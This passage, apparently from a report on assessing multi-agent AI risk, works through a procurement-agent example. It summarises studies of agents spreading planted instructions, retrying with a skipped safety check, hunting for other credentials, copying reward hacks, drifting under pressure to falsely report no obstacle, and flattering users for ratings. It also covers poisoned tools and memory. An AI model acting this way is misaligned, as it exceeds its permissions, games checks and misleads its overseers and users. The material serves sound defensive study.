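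| Construct | Does a count of messages expressing agreement measure coordination, or only politeness? |
| External | Will behaviour with ten simulated suppliers carry over to 400 real ones? |
| Consequential | What would it cost if the test missed a failure and the company relied on it to raise the payment limit? |

### What separate tests leave open

Suppose two agents each fail in 10% of runs. In 1,000 runs, each fails 100 times. If they fail in the same 100 runs, both fail in 10% of runs, and if their failures never coincide, both fail in 0%. The familiar answer of 1% (0.1 × 0.1) is right only if the failures are independent. Testing each agent separately for longer doesn't help, because it gives a more precise failure rate for each agent but no information about the overlap. For failure rates *a* and *b*, the limits are:

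max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(a, b)

The effect of overlapping failures depends on how the agents work together. If one agent checks the other, harm gets through only when both fail, so overlap increases the risk. If the agents tend to fail together, assuming that their failures are independent makes the checker look much more useful than it is. In a chain where both agents must succeed, overlap reduces the risk. If each agent fails in 10% of runs, the chain fails in 10% of runs when the failures always coincide and in 20% when they never do. Assuming independence gives 19%, which is a cautious estimate if the agents tend to fail together.

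In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured the overlap by giving pairs of agents retail and financial tasks, such as applying a refund policy or checking a transaction limit, and scoring the results with fixed code. The first agent always ran on the same small model from Mistral, while the second agent's model varied. Each pair handled 6,000 tasks.

| Second agent's model | First agent failed | Second agent failed | Both would fail if independent | Both failed |
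|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 19.9% | 38.2% |
| Different company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 14.0% | 33.1% |

Of the tasks that at least one agent failed, both agents failed 90% when they shared a model and 79% when their models came from different companies. Using different models weakened the statistical link between failures, but also using different companies made no consistent difference. A deployer should therefore measure how often both agents fail the same tasks, even if the checker's model comes from another company.

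In these pairs, the first agent passed its work to the second, so some errors may have been passed along with it. However, the same pattern appeared in two arrangements in which the agents never saw each other's work. Some tasks may also have been hard for any model. The failure rates were far higher than would be acceptable in a payment system, and the overlap could be different among rarer failures.

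### Certifying a group without assuming independence

Bhardwaj and colleagues also propose a way to calculate a minimum reliability for a group without assuming anything about how its failures are related:

1. Run the agents on the same tasks and record which ones pass. Three agents can produce eight patterns, from all passing to all failing.
2. Count how often each agent passes and how often each pair passes together. With four or more agents, count the trios too.
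3. Put a confidence interval around each of these rates, wide enough for all of them to hold at once with 95% confidence.
4. Have a computer search every way of dividing 100% among the patterns that fits the intervals, and report the lowest chance that all the agents pass.

If the intervals hold, the computer's search includes the true division, so the true reliability can't be below the reported floor. This kind of search is called a linear programme.

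An illustrative example, which ignores sampling error, shows how much pairwise pass rates add to the agents' separate rates. Three agents each pass 90% of tasks, and each pair passes together on 85%. The separate rates alone would allow all three to pass on anywhere from 70% to 90% of tasks. But the second and third agents each fail on 5 percentage points of the 90% that the first passes, so all three must pass on at least 80%. They can't all pass on more than 85%, because no pair does. The chance that all three fail can still be as high as 5%, compared with 0.1% if their failures were independent. A company that used them as three checks on the same payment and assumed independence could underestimate the risk of all three failing by a factor of 50.

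In a test of four agents on 717 tasks, all four passed 53.3% of the time. The method gave a lower bound on this rate of 24.6% using single agents and pairs, and 41.2% with trios added. Counting the runs in which all four passed gives a tighter lower bound of about 50%. The method is therefore most useful to a company that has tested its agents in smaller groups but never all together.

A standard statistical model of how failures occur together can overestimate the reliability of the whole system. Bhardwaj and colleagues constructed a case in which such a model matched the rates for each agent and each pair of agents but overestimated how often all three agents passed. The model's lower bound on that rate should have been correct 95% of the time, but it was correct in 36% of simulations with 250 tasks and 1% with 2,000. It did worse with more tasks because the extra data narrowed the uncertainty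 around an estimate that was still too high.

The team offers another certificate for companies that look at results as they arrive and stop testing when the results seem good enough. However often a company looks, its chance of certifying a system that falls short of the standard is at most 5%. But the certificate is permanent, and in one check the software kept it in force through 340 consecutive failures. This is mathematically correct, because the certificate concerns the evidence up to the moment of issue, but it means the certificate cannot warn a company that a system has started failing. Both methods also apply only to the tasks, model versions and connections tested, so a company would need new data after an upgrade.

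### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Someone must decide what counts as a failure before a system's reliability can be measured. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the Five Eyes agencies endorse, is a method for deciding this. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it from the idea that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as designed. The illustrative analysis below covers version 3 of the procurement agent and one supplier's agent.

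1. Name the losses. The company could lose money, run out of supplies or reveal confidential prices.
2. Name the hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss if circumstances are unfavourable. One is that the company has approved a payment it doesn't owe. Another is that a valid invoice remains unpaid. Each hazard implies a rule, such as never approving a payment that the company doesn't owe.
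3. Draw the control structure, showing who or what gives instructions and what information comes back. The finance director sets the procurement agent's limits, the agent sends approvals to the payment program, and the program reports what it has paid. The supplier's staff direct their own agent. The two agents exchange messages, but neither controls the other. In this drawing, the procurement agent learns about deliveries only from the supplier's agent.
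4. List the unsafe control actions. For each instruction, the analysts consider four ways in which it could create a hazard, as in the table below.
5. Work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

| How a control action can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| It doesn't happen when needed | The agent fails to approve a valid invoice, and the supplier stops delivering. |
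| It happens when it shouldn't | The agent approves an invoice that the company has already paid. |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent approves payment before the goods arrive. |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The agent lifts a hold on a supplier's account before an employee has checked the new bank details. |

The early payment could happen if the supplier's agent reports an order as "delivered" when the lorry leaves the depot, which is how the supplier uses the word. The procurement agent would then pay, because its instructions are to pay on delivery. The duplicate payment could similarly happen if the supplier's agent gets no reply for an hour and sends the invoice again under a new number. The procurement agent would look for repeated invoice numbers, find none and pay twice.

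Both agents would pass their own tests, because each company would test its agent against its own definitions. As simple remedies, the payment program could require a record from the company's own warehouse and look for repeated order numbers as well as repeated invoice numbers. The company should also reassess the risk if the supplier replaces its agent, by checking again what "delivered" means.

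STPA doesn't estimate how likely such mistakes are, so the company still needs tests or records to supply the probabilities in Kaplan and Garrick's triplets. The last step also depends on the analysts' imagination, and the drawing can include only the connections they know about.

### Two weeks with live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents in a less controlled setting. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, an open-source framework, running four on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had memory files and their own virtual machines, and they could use email, run commands and rewrite their own instructions. They communicated with people and with each other on the chat service Discord. For two weeks, 20 AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail. The paper describes 16 cases, including five that the team classes as failed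 attempts. Interaction between agents was central to six of the cases.

One researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write rules for the chat server and to keep a link to them in its memory. The researcher, who was not Ash's owner, could edit the rules and later added hostile instructions. Ash then removed people from the server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being asked. The paper doesn't report that Jarvis obeyed the rules, so the case shows how hostile instructions can reach a second agent but not that the second agent will follow them.

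In another case, a researcher emailed two agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor controlled the owner's Discord account. Both agents correctly rejected the email. But they checked the claim by asking that same Discord account, and each treated the other's agreement as support. An impostor who did control the account could have given the same answer. The second agent added little protection because it relied on the same evidence as the first.

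Other cases involved wasted effort and false information. Two agents told to reply to each other did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. That would cost 18 cents at $3 per million tokens, but one of the agents also set up a background task with no end date. In a test after the two weeks, a researcher posed as Ash's owner and made a false accusation against a named person. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts.

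Contact between agents also helped. Doug taught Mira how to download research papers. Doug later warned Mira about a suspicious request, and Mira then adopted a stricter policy. A researcher's attempts to make an agent broadcast hidden instructions to others all failed. Cutting agents off from each other could therefore remove some protection as well as some risk.

Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures can happen and did not try to estimate how often they do. The agents had few restrictions, the software was an early version with unreliable scheduling, and people started most of the actions. A company with strict identity checks would face different risks, but it could still use these cases as scenarios in its own simulations, for instance by giving two checkers the same compromised source.

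### How unsafe behaviour spreads

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Wu, Ying and colleagues at the Chinese company Tencent measured what agents do when they inherit unsafe work. They used 20 scenarios in three forms: a legitimate task, an openly harmful request, and a half-finished piece of harmful work with an instruction to continue. Across four model set-ups, agents did harm in 0% to 5% of the legitimate tasks and 40% to 95% of the inherited ones. The rate of harm was 5 to 45 percentage points higher for inherited work than for open requests. An agent that refuses a harmful request may therefore still continue the same work after a handoff.

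The team ran each case once, and seeing no harm in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate of harm of up to about 14%. A modified model wrote the unsafe work, and the agent received it as its own earlier history. This resembles an in-house handoff in which one agent takes over another's full record. A supplier's agent can normally send only messages, which may influence the receiving agent less.

A single bad handoff becomes a larger problem if the next agent passes the work on. In the team's simplest model, each affected agent hands work to *d* others before someone stops it, and each recipient adopts the unsafe behaviour with probability *q*. The behaviour tends to die out if *d* × *q* is below 1 and can keep spreading if it is above 1. If *q* is 0.4, two handoffs per agent give a product of 0.8, and the average outbreak reaches five agents, including the first. With three handoffs, the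 product is 1.2 and the outbreak may not stop by itself. The experiment covered only one handoff, so it did not show such an outbreak.

The Tencent team also looked for hidden connections in public systems for testing agents. In one system's default set-up, a program in one container could read a file from another over a shared network once the researchers gave it the address. An STPA diagram that treated the containers as separate would miss this link.

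In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) tracked how ideas spread among six agents working on a shared coding project. They instructed one agent to spread a belief, such as a love of whales or the supremacy of AI, using wording they had refined over many rounds to make it catch on. Harmful beliefs spread less easily than harmless ones, and the most advanced models were generally harder to influence. A short warning in the agents' instructions almost stopped the spread. The researchers call the risk "real but currently limited". The warning takes so little effort to add that it is worth using anyway, though it may work less well against an attacker who has prepared for it.

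*Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) reports a small experiment in which, on average, a third of the agents exposed to an unreliable neighbour were affected, whatever the shape of the network. The problem eventually reached 20% of the other agents when each agent had two connections and 33% when each had four, but a fifth connection made no difference.

### Systems that nobody owns

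The Gradient Institute's methods assume that one organisation can inspect and rerun every agent. This assumption already fails in version 3, where the supplier may refuse to name its agent's model or may change it overnight. A supplier with 500 customers is also unlikely to run joint tests with each of them. After a loss, each company would hold only part of the record. Shapira and colleagues warn that responsibility becomes harder to trace when one agent's action triggers another's.

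The company can still assess its own side by testing its controls against a simulated version of the supplier's agent that sends late, contradictory and hostile messages. Its contract can also require notice of changes and define words such as "delivered". These steps mainly protect the company itself. If hundreds of customers' agents respond to the same rumour by ordering the same part, each order may look sensible, but together they cause a shortage. A marketplace operator or a regulator might see the pattern, but no single customer could find it by testing its own agent.

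### Too many combinations to test

A company needs to test only the systems it plans to use, which is a much smaller task than testing every possible combination of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs and 120 trios. If each agent could run in any of three versions, there would be 59,049 possible systems, and testing each one 300 times would take nearly 18 million runs. Critics reasonably say that no company can do this.

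Frequent changes are a more serious difficulty. If each of the ten agents changes once a month, the company has a new system every three days on average. The company can use the STPA drawing to decide what to retest. If it adds a new invoice-reading tool, for example, it needs to retest the agents that use the tool and the agents that receive their output. It also needs a list of agents that share a model, a memory or a tool, because these agents can fail together without exchanging a message.

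The linear programme also has a limit, because the number of patterns doubles with each extra agent, from 256 for eight agents to more than a million for 20. For large groups, Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest certifying smaller groups and combining the results, which would give a less precise guarantee.

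## The view that limiting an agent's authority matters more than estimating its risk

A company that can't test every combination of agents can still limit how much money each agent can spend. If the payment program blocks any payment that would take the day's total above £15,000, it does so whether the request comes from a confused agent, a hijacked one or two agents that have misunderstood each other. Supporters of this view put most of their effort into such limits because a limit still works when the company has misjudged how likely the agent is to go wrong.

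In guidance published in May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its Five Eyes partners argue that limiting an agent's authority matters more than estimating its risk. They consider existing tests of agents immature because the results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions. Until tests and standards improve, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". An organisation should be able to keep working when an agent fails, undo what the agent did, and confine the damage to a small part of the business. The agencies still recommend estimating risk through threat modelling, testing and monitoring.

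### Five classes of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five classes and give a hypothetical example of each. The limits in the last column come from their recommendations.

| Class | Example | Limit that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An attacker exploits a procurement agent's broad access, as described earlier. | Give the agent only the access that its task requires. |
| Design and configuration | A customer-support agent uses a scheduling tool that nobody reviewed properly. An attacker takes over the tool, exploits permission decisions saved at start-up, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. | Check every request afresh and isolate agents from each other. |
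| Behaviour | An insider asks an agent that installs security patches to "clean up" the firewall logs too, and it deletes them. | Give the agent no write access to logs. |
| Structural | Agents keep replanning and passing on vague subtasks until the system runs short of resources. One then picks a malicious tool, which feeds harmful instructions to the others. | Cap each agent's use of resources and allow only approved tools. |
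| Accountability | Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and their scattered logs don't show which one caused the error. | Give each agent its own identity and keep one log of their exchanges. |

The patching example shows the appeal of this view. If the agent cannot delete logs, nobody needs to estimate how often insiders will ask it to.

### What the limits do for version 2

In the fraud described earlier, version 2 of the procurement agent approved 200 false invoices for £1,000 each. Suppose this happened at a rate of 20 invoices a day for ten working days. A daily limit on total payments, combined with a delay before the money leaves, puts a ceiling on the loss:

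loss ≤ C × max(0, T − H)

*C* is the daily limit, *T* is the number of working days until someone notices the fraud, and *H* is the number of days the company holds each payment and can still cancel it. With a limit of £15,000 and a two-day hold, the company loses at most £120,000 if someone notices after ten days, and at most £15,000 if someone notices after three.

The formula doesn't include the probability of fraud, which is the hardest number to estimate. But *T* is also an estimate, and the company needs to know its ordinary spending to choose *C*. If the agent pays 200 invoices a week at an average of £300, it needs £12,000 a day. A limit of £5,000 would reduce the possible loss from fraud, but it would also delay more than half of the legitimate payments by value.

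The agencies' other mechanisms also leave something to estimate. The details below are illustrative.

| Mechanism | Effect on version 2 | Estimate still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent can pay only suppliers on a list that it can't edit, so fraud becomes less likely. | How often honest work requires a new supplier |
| Check at every request | If an employee suspends a supplier at noon, the next payment fails, even if the agent started work at nine. This reduces the loss. | How quickly staff will spot a supplier they should suspend |
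| Credentials that expire | A stolen payment key works for 15 minutes instead of a year, so theft is less likely to succeed and costs less if it does. | How much a thief could take in 15 minutes |
| Separate identity | The company can cut off this agent without stopping others, so it can act sooner and lose less. | How long it takes to trace a bad payment to an agent |
| Rollback | Staff cancel the held payments and restore the last approved version of the agent, which reduces the loss. | How long a bad payment goes unnoticed |
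| Staged autonomy | The payment limit starts at £100 and rises with good results, so early mistakes cost less. | How often the agent makes harmful payments |

Many agents carry keys that work for whoever holds them, and, according to NIST's *Back to the Future*, people often leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Expiring credentials limit how long a stolen copy works. Some newer credentials also require the holder to prove possession of a separate secret, so a copy is useless without it. Neither measure helps if an attacker controls the agent through prompt injection, because the agent can obtain fresh credentials in the usual way.

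Rolling an agent back to an earlier version doesn't return money it has paid out or recall an email it has sent. The company has to make each type of action reversible separately. For example, it could hold payments for two days so that they can be cancelled, but suppliers may object to the delay.

Staged autonomy depends most on measurement. Suppose the company starts with a limit of £100 and sees 300 payments without harm. It can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of payments are harmful. At 200 payments a week, the expected loss is at most about £200 a week. To raise the limit to £1,000 and keep the same ceiling on expected loss, it would need about 3,000 harmless payments, or 15 weeks' worth. Even then, the record is little help in predicting attacks, because attackers have more to gain once the limit is £1,000. The agencies therefore also want rules that automatically restrict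 an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly.

### Which agent acted, and for whom

A company can't sensibly review an agent's permissions unless it knows how the agent has used them. Suppose the agent logs in with a finance manager's password. The log lists 60 payments approved under her name on Tuesday, and nobody can tell which ones she approved herself. The company therefore can't tell whether the agent ever needs to approve more than £500, and lowering the account's limit would lower the manager's limit too.

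NIST reports that people commonly share their passwords with agents. It recommends that each agent have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it.

The record also has to show who asked for the action. In the agencies' patching example, the agent had permission to delete the logs, but the insider who asked it to was outside the privileged IT group. Software can prevent such deletions by allowing an action only when both the agent and the person it acts for have permission. If version 2, which may approve up to £1,000, is working for a trainee who may approve up to £200, the £200 limit should apply.

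In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues proposed a NIST project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* to demonstrate how companies could limit agents' authority using existing standards. The project would link agents to the users who delegate work to them, record actions under the agent's own identity and track where its data came from. Much remains unsettled, and they ask the public how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and whether permissions can change automatically when it gains a tool. They also ask about data that becomes sensitive only in combination. For example, an employee might be allowed to look up any one supplier's prices but not to have an agent compile all of them.

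The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reports that, in a separate NIST consultation, companies including Okta and Cloudflare supported distinct identities for agents and permissions that can be withdrawn at machine speed. Some of these companies sell identity services, so their support is unsurprising. NIST's own project is still collecting comments, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The project's initial scope excludes outside agents from untrusted sources, so it leaves out much of the difficulty in version 3, where suppliers' agents send the messages.

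Even a perfect identity system can't show that an action was right. A hijacked agent would pay false invoices under its own name, and the log would correctly record which agent paid them.

### Low-risk advice and high-risk use

The Five Eyes agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, but they open the same guidance by noting that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They also advise human approval for deleting critical records, which would matter little if every organisation kept agents away from those records.

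One can read the guidance as offering newcomers a safe starting point and everyone else a way to limit damage. Someone still has to estimate a task's risk before calling it low. Version 2 looks low-risk if a manager considers one £1,000 payment, but much riskier if the manager considers 200 of them. The agencies themselves recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.

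People also remove limits that slow them down. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, start with permission checks bypassed. Almost half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. A deployer can prevent this by locking the limits centrally, but if the limits are too tight for ordinary work, employees may switch to an unapproved agent.

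### Permitted actions that combine into harm

An agent can do harm without exceeding any of its permissions. If the company lets version 2 read confidential contracts and send email on its own, the agent can send one supplier's prices to another. The agencies warn that agents may chain tools together in sequences nobody anticipated.

Agents have done similar things without any attacker. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases adapted from the company's internal incident log. One agent hit a login error and began searching configuration files for other keys. When a safety check failed before a software release, another agent tried again with an instruction to skip the check. In another case Anthropic reported, an agent couldn't upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but an automated check stopped it.

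Supporters of this view can respond by limiting combinations of permissions. The agencies suggest dividing work between agents with separate roles, such as one that reads and one that acts. The company could let one agent read contracts and another send email, and require a fixed form for anything passed between them. It would still need threat modelling or STPA to work out which combinations are dangerous. Limits can make the company less dependent on the probabilities in Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, but it still needs a good list of scenarios to choose good limits.

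### How well people review an agent's requests

The agencies want a person to decide on actions that have serious consequences or are hard to reverse. Anthropic measured how well people do this in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time.

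Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is the best available measurement of approval fatigue, the tendency to stop reading requests after approving many of them. But fatigue explains only part of the failure, because even testers who had seen few requests failed to refuse about five in six dangerous commands.

Anthropic used the experiment to support its auto mode, in which a second model checks the agent's actions. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and let 116 through. The testers refused only six of those 116, so using both checks would have raised the number blocked to 943.

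The figures may understate what a careful employee can do. The testers had no project of their own at stake, and a finance clerk may understand an invoice better than a tester understands a computer command. Auto mode also did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

Requests can be hard to judge even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the actions were approved automatically, a setting some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving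 it allows whatever the script contains.

People also approve too much when there are few requests. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action approved these seven 40% of the time. One of the seven was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved, and some of them may have welcomed the help. Excluding that call, the approval rate was 32%.

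Another group in Yan's study first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions that the agent asked about. Overall, this group blocked about 40% of the excessive actions, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. Both groups reported feeling in control. The study involved no real money or data, and it can't show why the people with rules approved more. But it suggests that a company should settle as many cases as it can with "allow" or "never", because "ask" only postpones the decision.

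A weak human check is more useful against repeated fraud than against a single disaster, because an employee has many chances to catch the fraud but only one to refuse an agent's request to delete the only copy of the contract archive. Suppose the employee has a 5% chance of catching each of version 2's false invoices, independent of the others. The employee will catch the first one after about 20 on average, worth £20,000 in total, and can then stop the rest. If the chance is 17%, the average falls to about six. In practice, false invoices in one fraud may look alike, so an employee who misses the first may well miss them all.

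*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as a limited resource. It argues that a malicious action is more likely to slip past a reviewer who gets 300 requests than one who gets five. This argument is based on modelling, not a study of human reviewers, but Anthropic's results suggest the same. Microsoft has proposed sending people only high-impact or uncertain actions, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). For version 2, this could mean asking an employee only about the five suppliers a week who change their bank details, not about all 200 invoices.

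Permission requests could also show whether the user can undo the action, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) recommends. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, so people may think harder about a whole plan than about each step. But many of those rejections may be about the plan's quality rather than its safety.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks and not letting anyone give an approval they would benefit from. For example, a manager waiting for a delivery shouldn't decide whether version 2 may pay the supplier early.

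## Whether an assessment still describes the agent in use

A manager who lets version 2 of the procurement agent approve payments is relying on an earlier assessment. That assessment can be wrong if the agent has changed since then or if the tests never resembled its real work. If agents change slowly and behave in tests as they do at work, a careful assessment with a few triggers for redoing it could stay accurate for months. If an agent can change within a day, the company has to monitor it while it runs. If the tests are misleading, testing every change only produces more misleading results, which is a reason to rely instead on limits to what the agent can do.

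### Agents that change themselves

Developers build some agents to improve with experience. A procurement agent might save notes on which replies pleased suppliers, write a small program for reading invoices, and use both the following month. It would then no longer match its baseline, even though nobody had released a new version.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured how such changes affect safety. They call self-improvement with harmful or unintended results "misevolution" and looked for it in an agent's model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which a system carries out steps and combines their results).

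| What changed | How it changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Models trained further on tasks they had generated themselves | All of them became less safe |
| Memory | A coding agent stored strategies from three rounds of software repairs | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Tools the agent wrote | Agents wrote a tool for a harmless task, then received a riskier one | On average, 65.5% of cases were unsafe |
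| Tools from outside | Agents took in public software with malicious code hidden in it | The most cautious model refused 7.28% of the time |
| Workflow | Software searched for the best-performing workflow over 20 rounds | Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% |

The retrained models became less safe gradually. In one experiment, models alternated between inventing and solving coding tasks for 200 training steps, and the researchers tested their safety every ten steps. An agent that operates a computer through its screen also stopped avoiding phishing sites after the training. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below where it started. Regular tests would catch such a slow decline, so it is no great problem for scheduled re-assessment. The decline also can't happen when a company rents a fixed model, because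 the agent can't retrain it.

Changes in memory are more worrying because ordinary agents have memories. Harmful requests to the coding agent succeeded 20.6% of the time after it had stored its strategies, up from 0.6%. In a separate experiment, the team wrote 40 cases in which an agent remembered how earlier customers had rated its actions. None of the models behaved unsafely without these memories, but with them, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro acted against the interests of the user or the company in more than 60% of cases by repeating whatever had earned good ratings. One medical agent, which remembered good ratings for reassurance, advised a user with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply.

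This kind of change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues also simulated 100 rounds of customer service and asked the agent ten test questions after every ten rounds. The agent stayed safe up to round 50 but was unsafe by round 60. Between those two tests, it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it. Ten questions are too few to measure the size of the change, but a company that tested at round 50 would have approved an agent that became unsafe within ten rounds.

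That result counts against re-assessment on a schedule. It also counts against testing after every change, unless a new memory is treated as a change. A company could queue new memories and test the agent with them once a week, though the agent would then learn more slowly. A cap on refunds would work without any of this testing. The easiest remedy, an instruction to treat memories as references and not as rules, cut the average unsafe rate in the rating experiments from 71.8% to 51.4%, which is still too high to approve a customer-service agent.

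In the experiments on tools, an agent might first write a program to unpack an archive into a folder. Later it had to unpack an archive that could contain a file path designed to overwrite part of the system. Across eight models, the tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly. Testing each new tool by itself would therefore miss nearly half the failures, which supports assessing parts together. The figures don't show how much reuse increased the risk, because an agent that wrote a new program each time might have made the same mistakes.

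For outside tools, the researchers hid malicious code in eight popular GitHub projects to make 371 samples. The six models they tested refused between 0.27% and 7.28% of the samples. Telling the best model to look for danger raised its refusal rate to 69%, so the agents' failure to check was much of the problem. It would be useful to know how many harmless projects the agents refused when given the same instruction.

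The workflow result is perhaps the strangest, because the new workflow, which generated three answers and selected one, looked harmless. But the selection step picked more detailed answers, so when someone requested malicious software, it picked a working version over one that only printed a message. Harmful requests succeeded 83.1% of the time, up from 54.4% before the change. No single part caused the increase, as people who want to assess whole systems would expect. A test before release would also have found the problem if it had measured safety as well as performance.

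All these experiments used simulated work, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tested. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) examines the same problem in agents that do AI research and expand their own memory and tools.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can also change because of what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check, for example by writing a program that recognises the test questions and can't do anything else. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions.

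When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything in the record to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, including agents from groups that rarely cheated alone. The cheating also carried over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% if they had seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% among the rest.

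Rejecting the cheat did little to prevent cheating. Most agents copied a cheat labeled "rejected", and in an experiment where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

Suppose two procurement agents share a record of finished invoices, and one starts marking invoices as checked without opening the contracts. The other agent passed all its tests when tested alone, but it may now do the same. This kind of spread is the best causal evidence so far for assessing agents as a group. If a runtime gate blocks a bad action but leaves it in the shared record, other agents may still learn it from there, so the company should also remove the rejected work from the record.

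Cheating may spread more easily than the harmful beliefs in the Mind Viruses experiments, because cheating helps an agent finish its task and a belief in the supremacy of AI doesn't. But Vaid needed tasks that an agent could cheat on, and a company can remove some opportunities to cheat, for instance by having the payment program confirm that the contract was open.

### Goal drift during a long task

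An agent may depart from its goal within a single episode, even if its model, memory and tools stay the same. Researchers call this goal drift. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then placed them in environments that pushed them towards competing goals. The best agent, which ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns from the earlier text.

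Later work found much more drift, but under different conditions. Jia, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, tested 12 models on 1,072 simulated scenarios and judged 67.7% of the episodes about drifting objectives unsafe. Those episodes lasted at most four turns, and an attacking model pressured the agent at each turn. The figure is therefore better evidence of how agents respond to an insistent person than of how they drift over time.

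One of their scenarios, on misleading information, shows how quickly this can happen. An agent preparing a status update for a building permit found in the records that the fire-safety inspection was still pending. After the attacker mentioned a deadline and discouraged a full review, the agent wrote that it had found no obstacle, and one message later it closed the permit. A supplier who keeps stressing that a payment is overdue could put the same pressure on version 3 of the procurement agent.

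Drift can also happen without anyone trying to cause it. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that received a vague request for a basic security check. Each step it took had some justification, but it kept changing the firewall and restarting services until nobody could reach the system. This was a demonstration, with no estimate of how often such failures occur.

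These cases are a reason to score risk at runtime, especially over the whole sequence of actions, because a short test before release may end before the agent starts to drift. The company could also keep its episodes short. If version 2 starts afresh for each invoice, it has less earlier text that could make it drift. None of these studies followed an agent through weeks of ordinary work, so how fast current models drift in such use is unknown.

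### Tools that change after approval

A company may assess its agent thoroughly and still know little about the tools the agent connects to. Deng and colleagues demonstrated this with skills, which are packages of instructions and code that add an ability to an agent. They made a malicious skill that silently replaced a legitimate one, so an ordinary user request produced the attacker's output. They also cite an audit by Liu and colleagues, which found security vulnerabilities in about 26% of the tools contributed by a user community.

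A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker could exploit, so the 26% figure doesn't mean that a quarter of the tools were malicious or had become worse since publication. Still, if a company picked ten such tools at random, and each had an independent 26% chance of being vulnerable, it would have about a 95% chance of getting at least one vulnerable tool. To do better than that, it would have to inspect the tools.

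Tools sometimes turn malicious after people have come to trust them. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an MCP server for sending email, had begun copying every message to an outside address after a series of harmless versions. A company that had approved an earlier version and accepted updates automatically would have exposed its emails without changing anything itself.

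The case supports testing every change, as long as the company pins the tool to one version and treats each update as a change, though an old version also keeps its old vulnerabilities. The case gives less support to runtime scoring, because the tool made the extra copy internally and the agent's own request to send an email would have looked normal to a monitor. To stop the leak, the company would have needed a control outside both the agent and the tool, such as a mail system that refuses unknown recipients.

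### How much depends on the model

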